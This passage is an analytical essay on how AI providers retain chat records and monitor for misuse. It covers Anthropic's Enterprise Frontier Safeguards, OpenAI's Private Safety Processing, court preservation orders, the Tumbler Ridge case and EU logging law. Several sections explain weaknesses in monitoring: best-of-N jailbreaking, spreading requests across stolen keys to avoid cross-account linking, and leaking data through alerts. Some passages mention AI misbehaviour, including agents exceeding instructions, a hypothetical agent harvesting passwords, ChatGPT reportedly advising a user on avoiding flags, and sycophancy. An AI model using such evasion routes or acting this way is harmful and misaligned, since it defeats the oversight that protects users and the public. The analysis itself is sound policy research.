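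Anthropic's main argument was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which are better reasons for keeping text as long as 30 days, because a hacking campaign can last for weeks, while an automated best-of-N attack could be over in an afternoon. Even 30 days is too short to catch a patient misuser, as the earlier example of 96 requests over 60 days showed.

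Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, added stolen credentials to the reasons for keeping prompts. A provider can't distinguish a bank from someone using its stolen API key unless the provider knows how the bank normally behaves. But this is a stronger argument for keeping metadata than for keeping text. If a thief uses the key at night from an unfamiliar server, the provider may be able to detect the theft from timestamps and network addresses alone. The text would mainly help an investigator find out what the thief did.

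By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the text stays with Amazon or Google.

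Eligible customers can also get logs of staff access and encrypt the data with their own key. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account, where it can audit the key's use and remove Anthropic's access. Even if the access logs are tamper-proof, customers who can't see them have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how often its staff read conversations.

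In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also warned of real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy requirements, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This claim is too sweeping because the GDPR lets companies store personal data with a supplier under certain conditions.

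Anthropic itself lists more specific objections. A company that lets another firm hold its sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some companies also hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's staff aren't among those people, so having them review the material carefully doesn't solve the problem.

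### How the two companies moved the records

On August 19, ten weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and said the system would let it continue to offer zero data retention. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says the two companies disagreed about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals it keeps. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep that content and the provider to keep the alert.

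Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. The company says more than 100 customers helped develop the system, so work on it probably began well before OpenAI's preview. As The Stack noted, Anthropic still required monitoring but would let customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement mainly to customers' own internal business applications and says Anthropic may withdraw it, including in response to misuse. It now also covers Fable 5.2, which came under the 30-day rule on November 9.

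For nearly three months, selected customers could use these models without the text storage that Anthropic had called necessary in June, although real-time classifiers still checked their requests. Anthropic may have reasonably judged that established companies were less likely than unknown customers to misuse the models, but if so, it could have made the exception in June.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. It had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to that paper for further terms. EFS entered public beta on November 23.

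### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank uses Claude for a programming agent. Over three days, the agent collects passwords from internal documents and then uses them to enter a database that it has no permission to use. Under EFS, the bank's records would go through these steps:

1. The bank sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, with an encryption key that it controls.
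2. The agent sends a request to Claude. Real-time classifiers check it and find nothing wrong.
3. EFS writes an encrypted record to the bank's storage, and the provider deletes its temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
4. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of these records and looks for patterns across requests.
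5. If the software finds the stolen passwords being reused, it creates an alert called a Safety Case.
6. The bank's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

The bank still has to keep the records for 30 days. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Amazon runs the monitoring software for customers who use Bedrock, and Google runs it for customers who use its managed version of Claude. All the data stays in the provider's cloud, and neither the provider's staff nor Anthropic's can read the conversations.

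Metz reports that the software makes occasional 15-minute scans. An agent that could do damage in a few minutes might finish before a scan found anything, so stopping fast attacks still depends mainly on the real-time classifiers.

Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that a Safety Case includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic also gets an alert and some monitoring metadata. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the company can't access the related conversations.

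Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. To review a case, the bank may therefore need its own copy of the conversation or an approved way to open the flagged records. The format gives employees some protection, because their managers can't simply browse 30 days of prompts in this storage, though managers may still be able to read the same prompts in the company's other logs.

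Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. This helps because the customer knows what work it authorised. In tests by Snowflake, which endorsed EFS, nearly all flagged sessions were authorised work, which would have been very hard for Anthropic to establish from the text alone. However, a small company may not have anyone qualified to review the alerts.

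On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers only requests sent through the Messages API, the standard interface for exchanging messages with Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for their own cloud storage and related operations.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's design also uses automated software to look for patterns across requests. The customer stores the text under ZDR, while in another version OpenAI stores it, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff have no copy of those keys, but the monitoring software must be able to decrypt the text to read it.

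When the software detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff can't read the flagged conversation. The software looks for misuse by people and for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by continuing after someone has told them to stop.

A customer that disputes a decision can investigate using its own records and appeal by sharing relevant parts with OpenAI. But a customer flagged by mistake may then have to give up some privacy to keep its access. A law firm, for example, might need to show OpenAI a privileged document to prove that its request was innocent. If it can't share the document, it has to rely on OpenAI believing its description.

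The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false positives. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so readers can't judge from them how well either system works.

### The retention modes that OpenAI can still impose

OpenAI's developer documentation describes six arrangements for text used in abuse monitoring:

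| Mode | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days at OpenAI, longer in some cases | Software and staff |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, with rare exceptions for images and files | Software, during processing |
| ZDR | None, with the same exceptions | Software, during processing |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Software |
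| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted at OpenAI | Software, and staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Flagged text at OpenAI | Software and staff |

The two modes without monitoring records differ in what product features may store. For example, the Responses API, which developers use to get answers from a model, normally saves responses for at least 30 days so an application can use them later. ZDR turns off this storage, but Modified Abuse Monitoring doesn't. Even under ZDR, some features, such as file uploads, keep data until the customer deletes it. In all modes, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so staff can review and report them.

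OpenAI can impose the last two modes on specific customers who already have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring by making particular models ineligible for those terms. It must first notify the customer in writing. For Safety Retention, it must also have a reasonable need to investigate or prevent severe risks. The documentation lists no such condition for Private Retention, previously called Eyes Off.

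OpenAI has kept the right to require retention from individual customers, even though it presented its system as an alternative to such requirements. Private Retention is less intrusive than Anthropic's June rule because it normally excludes human review. Safety Retention gives staff access to flagged conversations, much as Anthropic's rule does.

### What each arrangement lets a provider do

This table compares the default arrangement with Anthropic's June rule and the two customer-controlled designs. The entries for matching across customers are partly inferred from who holds the text.

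| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can match across customers | How it can investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention at OpenAI | Text and metadata | Both | Staff can read the text |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Metadata, and text under access controls | Both, at least among direct customers | Approved reviewers can read flagged text |
| Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Alert category and severity, and account metadata | Alerts and metadata | It needs text from the customer |
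| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Alerts and monitoring metadata | Alerts and metadata | It relies on the customer's report |

Both customer-controlled designs can detect more than plain ZDR because they keep a record that the software can search. Gogia says in the CBINEWS article that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He adds that ZDR moves the burden of forensic work to the customer.

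### What customers and outsiders can verify

A customer that controls the storage and the key can log each time the monitoring software opens a record or uses the key, and can cut off the software's access. But the logs don't show what the software does with the text after decrypting it. If a provider secretly changed the software to copy every prompt, the customer's logs could look the same as before.

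Confidential computing could make this kind of cheating much harder. A processor encrypts the memory a program runs in, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. The processor can also produce a signed statement containing a hash of the program it loaded, which is called remote attestation. For log analysis, the customer's key service would compare this hash with one the customer had approved and release the key only if they matched. If someone added a line that copied the prompts, the hash would change and the program wouldn't get the key.

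The idea of confidential inference predates the dispute. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) set out its design principles and security risks. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such techniques can support safety checks without routine human access and offer stronger guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

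Updates are a particular problem for misuse detection. A matching hash proves which program is running but not what it does, so somebody has to inspect the code. Providers have good reason not to publish it, because attackers could use it to evade the detector. An independent auditor could inspect it privately, but each new detector would change the hash and need another inspection. A customer might have to choose between approving updates without a proper check and running a detector that hasn't been updated for the latest attacks.

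The hardware isn't fully reliable either. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. The agency says it still adds a significant layer of defence and, if used correctly, may make attacks from the host machine harder.

Limiting what an alert can contain provides some protection even if the software is malicious. If an alert can give only one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, it has 100 possible values, which is less than seven bits of information, or about one character of text. The software could leak a prompt only by sending a great many alerts, which the customer might notice. Free-text explanations or detailed metadata would weaken this protection.

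OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing while the model processes a request. ZDR doesn't cover this stage, because it concerns only what the provider keeps afterwards. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside isolated hardware whose security others can check. OpenAI announced the system on September 29 and began testing it with a small group of customers on November 25, but hasn't announced a price.

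If OpenAI can't see requests during processing either, its safety software has to run inside the protected hardware. The privacy guarantee and misuse detection would then depend on the same attested software, so a mistake in approving it could undermine both.

### When the customer is the misuser

The customer-controlled designs work best when the customer wants to find the culprit, such as an employee, a runaway agent or someone using a stolen key. A dishonest customer can ignore the alert or report that the work was authorised. It may also try to delete the stored records or withdraw the key to them. The provider would then have to treat missing records as a reason to suspend service, because otherwise anyone misusing the system could switch off monitoring.

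Even if the provider keeps the records, it has little evidence to act on. In Snowflake's tests, 3.4% of alerts were confirmed violations. If the provider's alerts were equally imprecise and it suspended every flagged customer, about 97% of the suspensions would be wrong. Repeated alerts of the same severe type would be stronger evidence, but authorised security work can also trigger false alarms every day.

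OpenAI could respond by imposing Safety Retention, which lets its staff read what its software flags from then on. But the required notice would warn whoever was misusing the service, and they could stop or move to another provider. OpenAI also couldn't read the conversations that had made it suspicious unless the customer shared them.

Both companies reduce this risk by choosing who gets the protections. OpenAI has to approve customers for ZDR, and Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing it doesn't guarantee access. Screening should keep out many front companies set up for misuse. It is less useful when an approved company sells a product built on Claude, because that company may know little about the people sending the requests. Anthropic already lets the companies that sell certain products extend the temporary ZDR arrangement to their eligible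 business customers.

### Linking misuse across customers

Anthropic defended retention partly by saying it needed to correlate data across accounts. EFS can do this for the employees and agents of one bank, whose records are in the same storage. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August one says whether the monitoring software can compare different customers' text.

If it can't, the provider loses some of the evidence used to link accounts. In the earlier example, five accounts shared an unusual prompt template, and other features connected them in a chain. Without the template, accounts A and B would still have the same payment card and timing, but their score would fall from 29.9 to 18.4. The score for B and C, which shared a server, would fall from 27.6 to 16.1. All four links would be below the threshold of 26.9, so the accounts would no longer be grouped.

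The monitoring software could send a fingerprint of the template instead of the text. An ordinary hash would match only identical templates. A fingerprint that also matched similar templates would be more useful, but it would reveal more about the customer's text.

This may matter little for campaigns such as the mass copying of Claude's answers, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Such accounts are unlikely to qualify for ZDR, so the provider can normally keep their text. The bigger weakness involves the theft of business customers' credentials, which Anthropic gave as a reason for retention. If a thief spreads 96 harmful requests evenly across keys stolen from four companies, each company's records contain only 24. The provider might notice that the requests came from the same server or set off four alerts of the same type, but a careful thief could avoid both.

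New attacks may also be harder to recognize. If someone planted the same malicious instruction in forty companies' support tickets, Anthropic might receive forty similar alerts without learning that the wording was the same. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train classifiers, so it would need examples from elsewhere, such as accounts with standard retention, to build a detector for the new attack. It could then run the detector over the 30 days of text in EFS customers' storage. Those customers would benefit from detectors built with other people's conversations while contributing very little text themselves.

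### No such option for consumers

People who use Claude or ChatGPT through a personal plan can't choose either design. Anthropic's June rule didn't affect its Free, Pro and Max plans because the company already kept those conversations. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and that zero data retention never applied to them.

Most individuals have no cloud storage account suitable for these systems, but this only partly explains the difference. OpenAI's Private Retention keeps encrypted text on OpenAI's own servers, so customers don't need their own storage, and it normally allows only automated review. A consumer version seems technically possible.

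Investigating alerts would be harder for consumer accounts, though, because a bank has a security team that can review an employee's conversation, while an individual would be reviewing their own. The provider also knows much less about someone who signed up with an email address than about a bank. These are good reasons to let the provider's staff read some flagged consumer conversations, but not to deny unflagged ones the same protection from human reading that business customers get.

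## What else chat records are used for: courts, police and human reviewers

Providers store conversations from personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts, and others may want them for reasons unrelated to misuse. Newspapers have sought ChatGPT records for a lawsuit, Canadian ministers have asked why police never received some, and contractors have read others to improve the model.

A chat record can harm the person in it at three points. Collecting it may stop them from writing honestly. While it is stored, a thief, a court or a curious employee could get access to it. Using it for a new purpose can have consequences the person never expected. Deleting records sooner reduces the second harm, but it doesn't help someone whose conversation a stranger read before it was deleted.

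### Deleted chats in a copyright lawsuit

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs because an answer that reproduces an article is direct evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI preserve all the logs. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket duty to preserve logs, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

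By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep those chats without a court order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), this affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and most API customers. It didn't affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no text to preserve.

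In a letter to the judge, OpenAI (2025) said the order would make it disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it already had. Wang wasn't convinced. She had earlier described a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, the remaining chats would understate the copying. For example, if a tenth of all chats had been deleted, and 5% of those reproduced articles compared with 1% of the retained chats, the true share would be 1.4%.

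Her concern was reasonable but hypothetical, and most of the deleted chats surely had nothing to do with newspapers. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness on May 1 would have expected it to be gone by the end of the month. OpenAI had to preserve newly deleted chats until September 26, and in October the company said it would still store some user data from April to September 2025. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs already saved under the order would remain accessible in the case.

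The harm here came almost entirely from keeping the records. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. That limited the risk to users, but it also meant that nobody could search the preserved chats for misuse, so users got no safety benefit from the longer log.

By November 2025, Wang had separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million users' chats with identifying details removed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked her to withdraw the order, saying it knew of no court that had demanded personal information on such a scale. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

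Whether 20 million is excessive depends on how rare the copying is. A random sample of about 38,000 chats would be enough to estimate a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. But if only one chat in a million reproduces an article, a sample of 38,000 would most likely contain none, while 20 million would contain about 20. The other side therefore needs more strangers' conversations when the evidence is rarer, just as a provider needs more logs to find a rare violation.

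### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence. After human reviewers examined the account, OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police.

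In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. But the families and others suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. If so, the monitoring worked and the failure was in the decision that followed, as it later was before the Hugging Face intrusion.

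The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but discovered the account only after her name became public. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged. Banning an account without a referral can leave the provider knowing less than before, because the user may continue where the provider isn't looking.

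OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for online safety legislation, said the company had made "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

OpenAI had changed its referral rules some months before O'Leary's letter. Under the new rules, a user can qualify as an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the banned account today, it would refer the account to police. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated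 flags.

### Who decides when to call the police

Canadian privacy law allows but doesn't require a company to give personal information to the authorities if it sees a risk of significant harm, as Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains. OpenAI could therefore set its own threshold for disclosure. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, objected that internal review alone isn't enough when public safety is at stake, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

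In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, which would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in crisis situations. A new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact police, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's global revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

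The threshold may stay undefined for a long time. Officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, which would put the regulator in place around the end of 2028. The bill still wasn't law in late September 2026, when British Columbia's attorney general was also seeking changes to the Criminal Code. In CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the law professor Robert Diab argues that existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough.

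OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist, who in California must protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The licensing argument may succeed in court, but it doesn't settle what a company should do once its staff have read something alarming.

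TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites two law professors who see problems with the comparison to therapists. Bryan Choi says the law doesn't currently recognize a special relationship between a chatbot and its user, as it does between a therapist and a patient. Chinmayi Sharma points out that therapists are trained to assess threats and are held to strict professional standards, while AI companies have neither the expertise nor the accountability.

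### The risk of reporting innocent people

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a lower threshold could also lead to police investigations or worse for people who were never going to hurt anyone. The same standard would presumably extend to email and almost everything else people write online, Geist argues.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Suppose 900 of them are planning serious violence, and that automated flagging and human review together identify 90% of these. The number of innocent people reported would depend on how often the process wrongly refers someone:

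| Innocent users wrongly referred | Correct referrals | Wrong referrals | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 810 | About 90,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 810 | About 9,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 810 | About 900 | 47% |

The numbers of planners and errors are invented, but any service this large faces the same problem. When a flag inside a company is wrong, a reviewer loses a few minutes and the user loses some privacy, but a wrong referral could send armed police to a novelist's home. Even the last row, which assumes a far lower error rate than most detectors achieve, has about 900 such cases.

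Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the TechCentral.ie article that current technology can't reliably distinguish someone writing about a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He argues that a credible threat shows up only in behaviour across several sessions. If he's right, protecting writers from wrongful referrals would require more logging. Sharma adds that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag minority groups disproportionately. Her concern is plausible, but she presents it as a warning rather than a measured result.

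It's also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, an opinion column in Diario Las Américas, argues against mandatory reporting by noting that police already knew the attacker and had once removed guns from her home, then returned them to their legal owner. But the police didn't know what she had written to ChatGPT, and knowing might have led them to treat her differently.

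Geist would rather have companies disclose their safety policies and how they apply them. This would help outsiders judge the threshold without exposing any user's conversations. It wouldn't show whether a company had applied the threshold correctly in a particular case, and the families' lawsuits depend partly on that question.

### Contractors reading ordinary conversations

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises the report, which was based on leaked documents and training materials. The contractors read an excerpt, describe what the user wanted, and rate several possible answers from one to seven. The aim is to make ChatGPT less flattering and more restrained, for example by having it use fewer emojis.

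Project Lily's contractors read ordinary conversations rather than flagged ones, so the users had typically done nothing to prompt a review. According to the report, some had explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential.

Contractors don't see usernames, and a program called Privacy Filter first removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and details whose significance depends on context, particularly in short conversations. The contractors also get a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user from earlier conversations, and the summary can include a location.

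Such details can identify someone in combination. Suppose a summary describes a vet with twins in a town of 20,000 people. If one resident in 2,000 is a vet and one in 50 has twins, the expected number of people who are both is

20,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/50 = 0.2

if the two are unrelated. A contractor who knew a vet with twins in that town would probably have found the user. Clio's privacy standard would count such a combination as private, but a filter that looks mainly for names and numbers could let all three details through.

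The setting that permits this use is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and off for business and education customers. Turning it off doesn't protect earlier conversations, so someone who learns of the practice can't withdraw what they have already written. Keeping the records therefore adds to the harm from using them. 404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI didn't answer directly, but later pointed to a page saying that people may review content to improve the model.

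Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses them only for users who have opted in, and Google discloses the practice more openly than OpenAI. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some personalisation projects may see certain personal information. Human ratings probably make the answers better, and excessive flattery is a danger to vulnerable users. But a company could get many of those ratings from volunteers who know that somebody will read their conversations.

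### Evidence that people avoid sensitive topics

The best-known studies of self-censorship concern reading and searching. In June 2013 newspapers revealed, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after. His method fits a line to the traffic and allows it to jump and change slope in June 2013:

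views = *a* + *bt* + *c* × after + *d* × (months since June 2013) × after

Here *t* is the month, and "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *c* measures the immediate change, and *d* measures the change in the trend. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the calculation, and their trend changed from rising to falling.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by about two percentage points relative to the others. Both studies suggest that people avoided lawful topics, but the size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high just before the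 disclosures because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013.

The results apply only partly to chatbots. They concern a sudden revelation about government surveillance, and people may worry less about a company that openly keeps their chat history. But a conversation reveals much more than a page view because it contains the person's own account of their problems. The requests for confidentiality in Project Lily's material suggest that some users confide in ChatGPT because they don't realise who might read it, so their openness isn't good evidence that they don't mind being read.

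Experts cited by TechCentral.ie fear that monitoring could discourage people from using chatbots for mental-health support. If so, those people would lose some help, and providers would miss some warnings of violence or suicide. This is a prediction, and the Wikipedia and Google studies can't show how many chatbot users would stop.

The preservation order offers a way to measure whether people avoid sensitive topics when they know deleted chats are kept. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it was keeping deleted consumer chats, but Enterprise and Edu chats were exempt. Suppose the share of conversations about health then fell from 6.0% to 5.4% among consumers and from 2.0% to 1.9% among exempt customers. The estimated effect would be a drop of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 percentage points. Edu would be a poor comparison on its own because students stop working in June. A system like Clio could count the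 topics, but it would have to analyse sensitive chats to do so.

### What victims lose without a record

The Tumbler Ridge families can challenge OpenAI's account of June 2025 partly because records of the attacker's conversations survive. If OpenAI had deleted the banned account's text after 30 days, the text would have been gone by the end of July, more than six months before the attack. No one could judge from a stored risk score whether the reviewers' alleged recommendation was sound.

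Police also needed the records. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police as saying every company asked for information in the investigation had complied. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, including whether the responses could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September 2026 and that OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

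Even when chat records exist, victims may not be able to use them. OpenAI's lawyers are trying to block the release of thousands of messages between the attacker and ChatGPT. Sealing the messages could protect other people she mentioned, but it would also protect OpenAI from embarrassment, so the company shouldn't decide whether they are sealed. A judge could let the families' lawyers read them without publishing them.

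Providers could keep conversations from accounts they ban for violence much longer than other conversations, and let outsiders read them only with a court's permission. This would preserve the evidence in cases like Tumbler Ridge while most users' chats were still deleted on a short schedule. It would most harm people banned by mistake, whose most alarming-looking conversations would stay on file for years. They would need a way to appeal and, if they won, to have the conversations deleted.

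## European rules on logging AI systems and monitoring workers

European law requires some organisations to keep AI logs and limits what they may put in them. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must be able to justify the personal data it holds. In 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that Amazon hadn't justified keeping detailed data on its warehouse workers for 31 days.

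### Logs that the AI Act requires

The logging duty covers only high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or help employers choose and evaluate staff, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A programming agent or the shop's support agent would not normally be high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to most of the logs in the earlier cases.

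The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor its product after sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces these three purposes.

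Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, providers must work out which fields the three purposes require.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial-services law, which may mean keeping them longer. If a bank has a zero data retention agreement with its model supplier, it can't rely on the supplier to keep the evidence.

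Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. The article does not give workers the right to block the system, but national law can give them more power. In Germany, for example, works councils take part in decisions about technical equipment that can monitor staff.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028.

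### The unfinished logging standard

Two technical standards are meant to specify the details. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was final, though the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it at that stage in September. The standard describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information.

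The European draft standard is closer to the law. The European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, sent the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their members for comment in May. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. The draft refers readers to the international standard for further help. Because the choice of events depends on each system's risks, even the finished standard may not give a bank a ready-made list of fields to log.

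Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the European Commission formally recognises a standard written for the Act, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard, less than six months before the duties begin.

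*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough to comply with the Act, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people who don't really check what the AI did. This is persuasive in a case like that of a loan officer who approves every recommendation unread, since a system log would show only normal approvals. But closing this gap means recording how carefully employees check the AI's work, and so monitoring them more closely.

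### What the GDPR limits

Much of an AI log is personal data, because it concerns identifiable customers or employees. Replacing names with staff codes doesn't change this while the employer can still match codes to people. Four requirements matter most:

- **Data minimisation:** the organisation may process only the data it needs for a stated purpose.
- **Storage limitation:** it may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires.
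- **Legal basis:** it needs one of six grounds for using the data, such as consent or a legal obligation.
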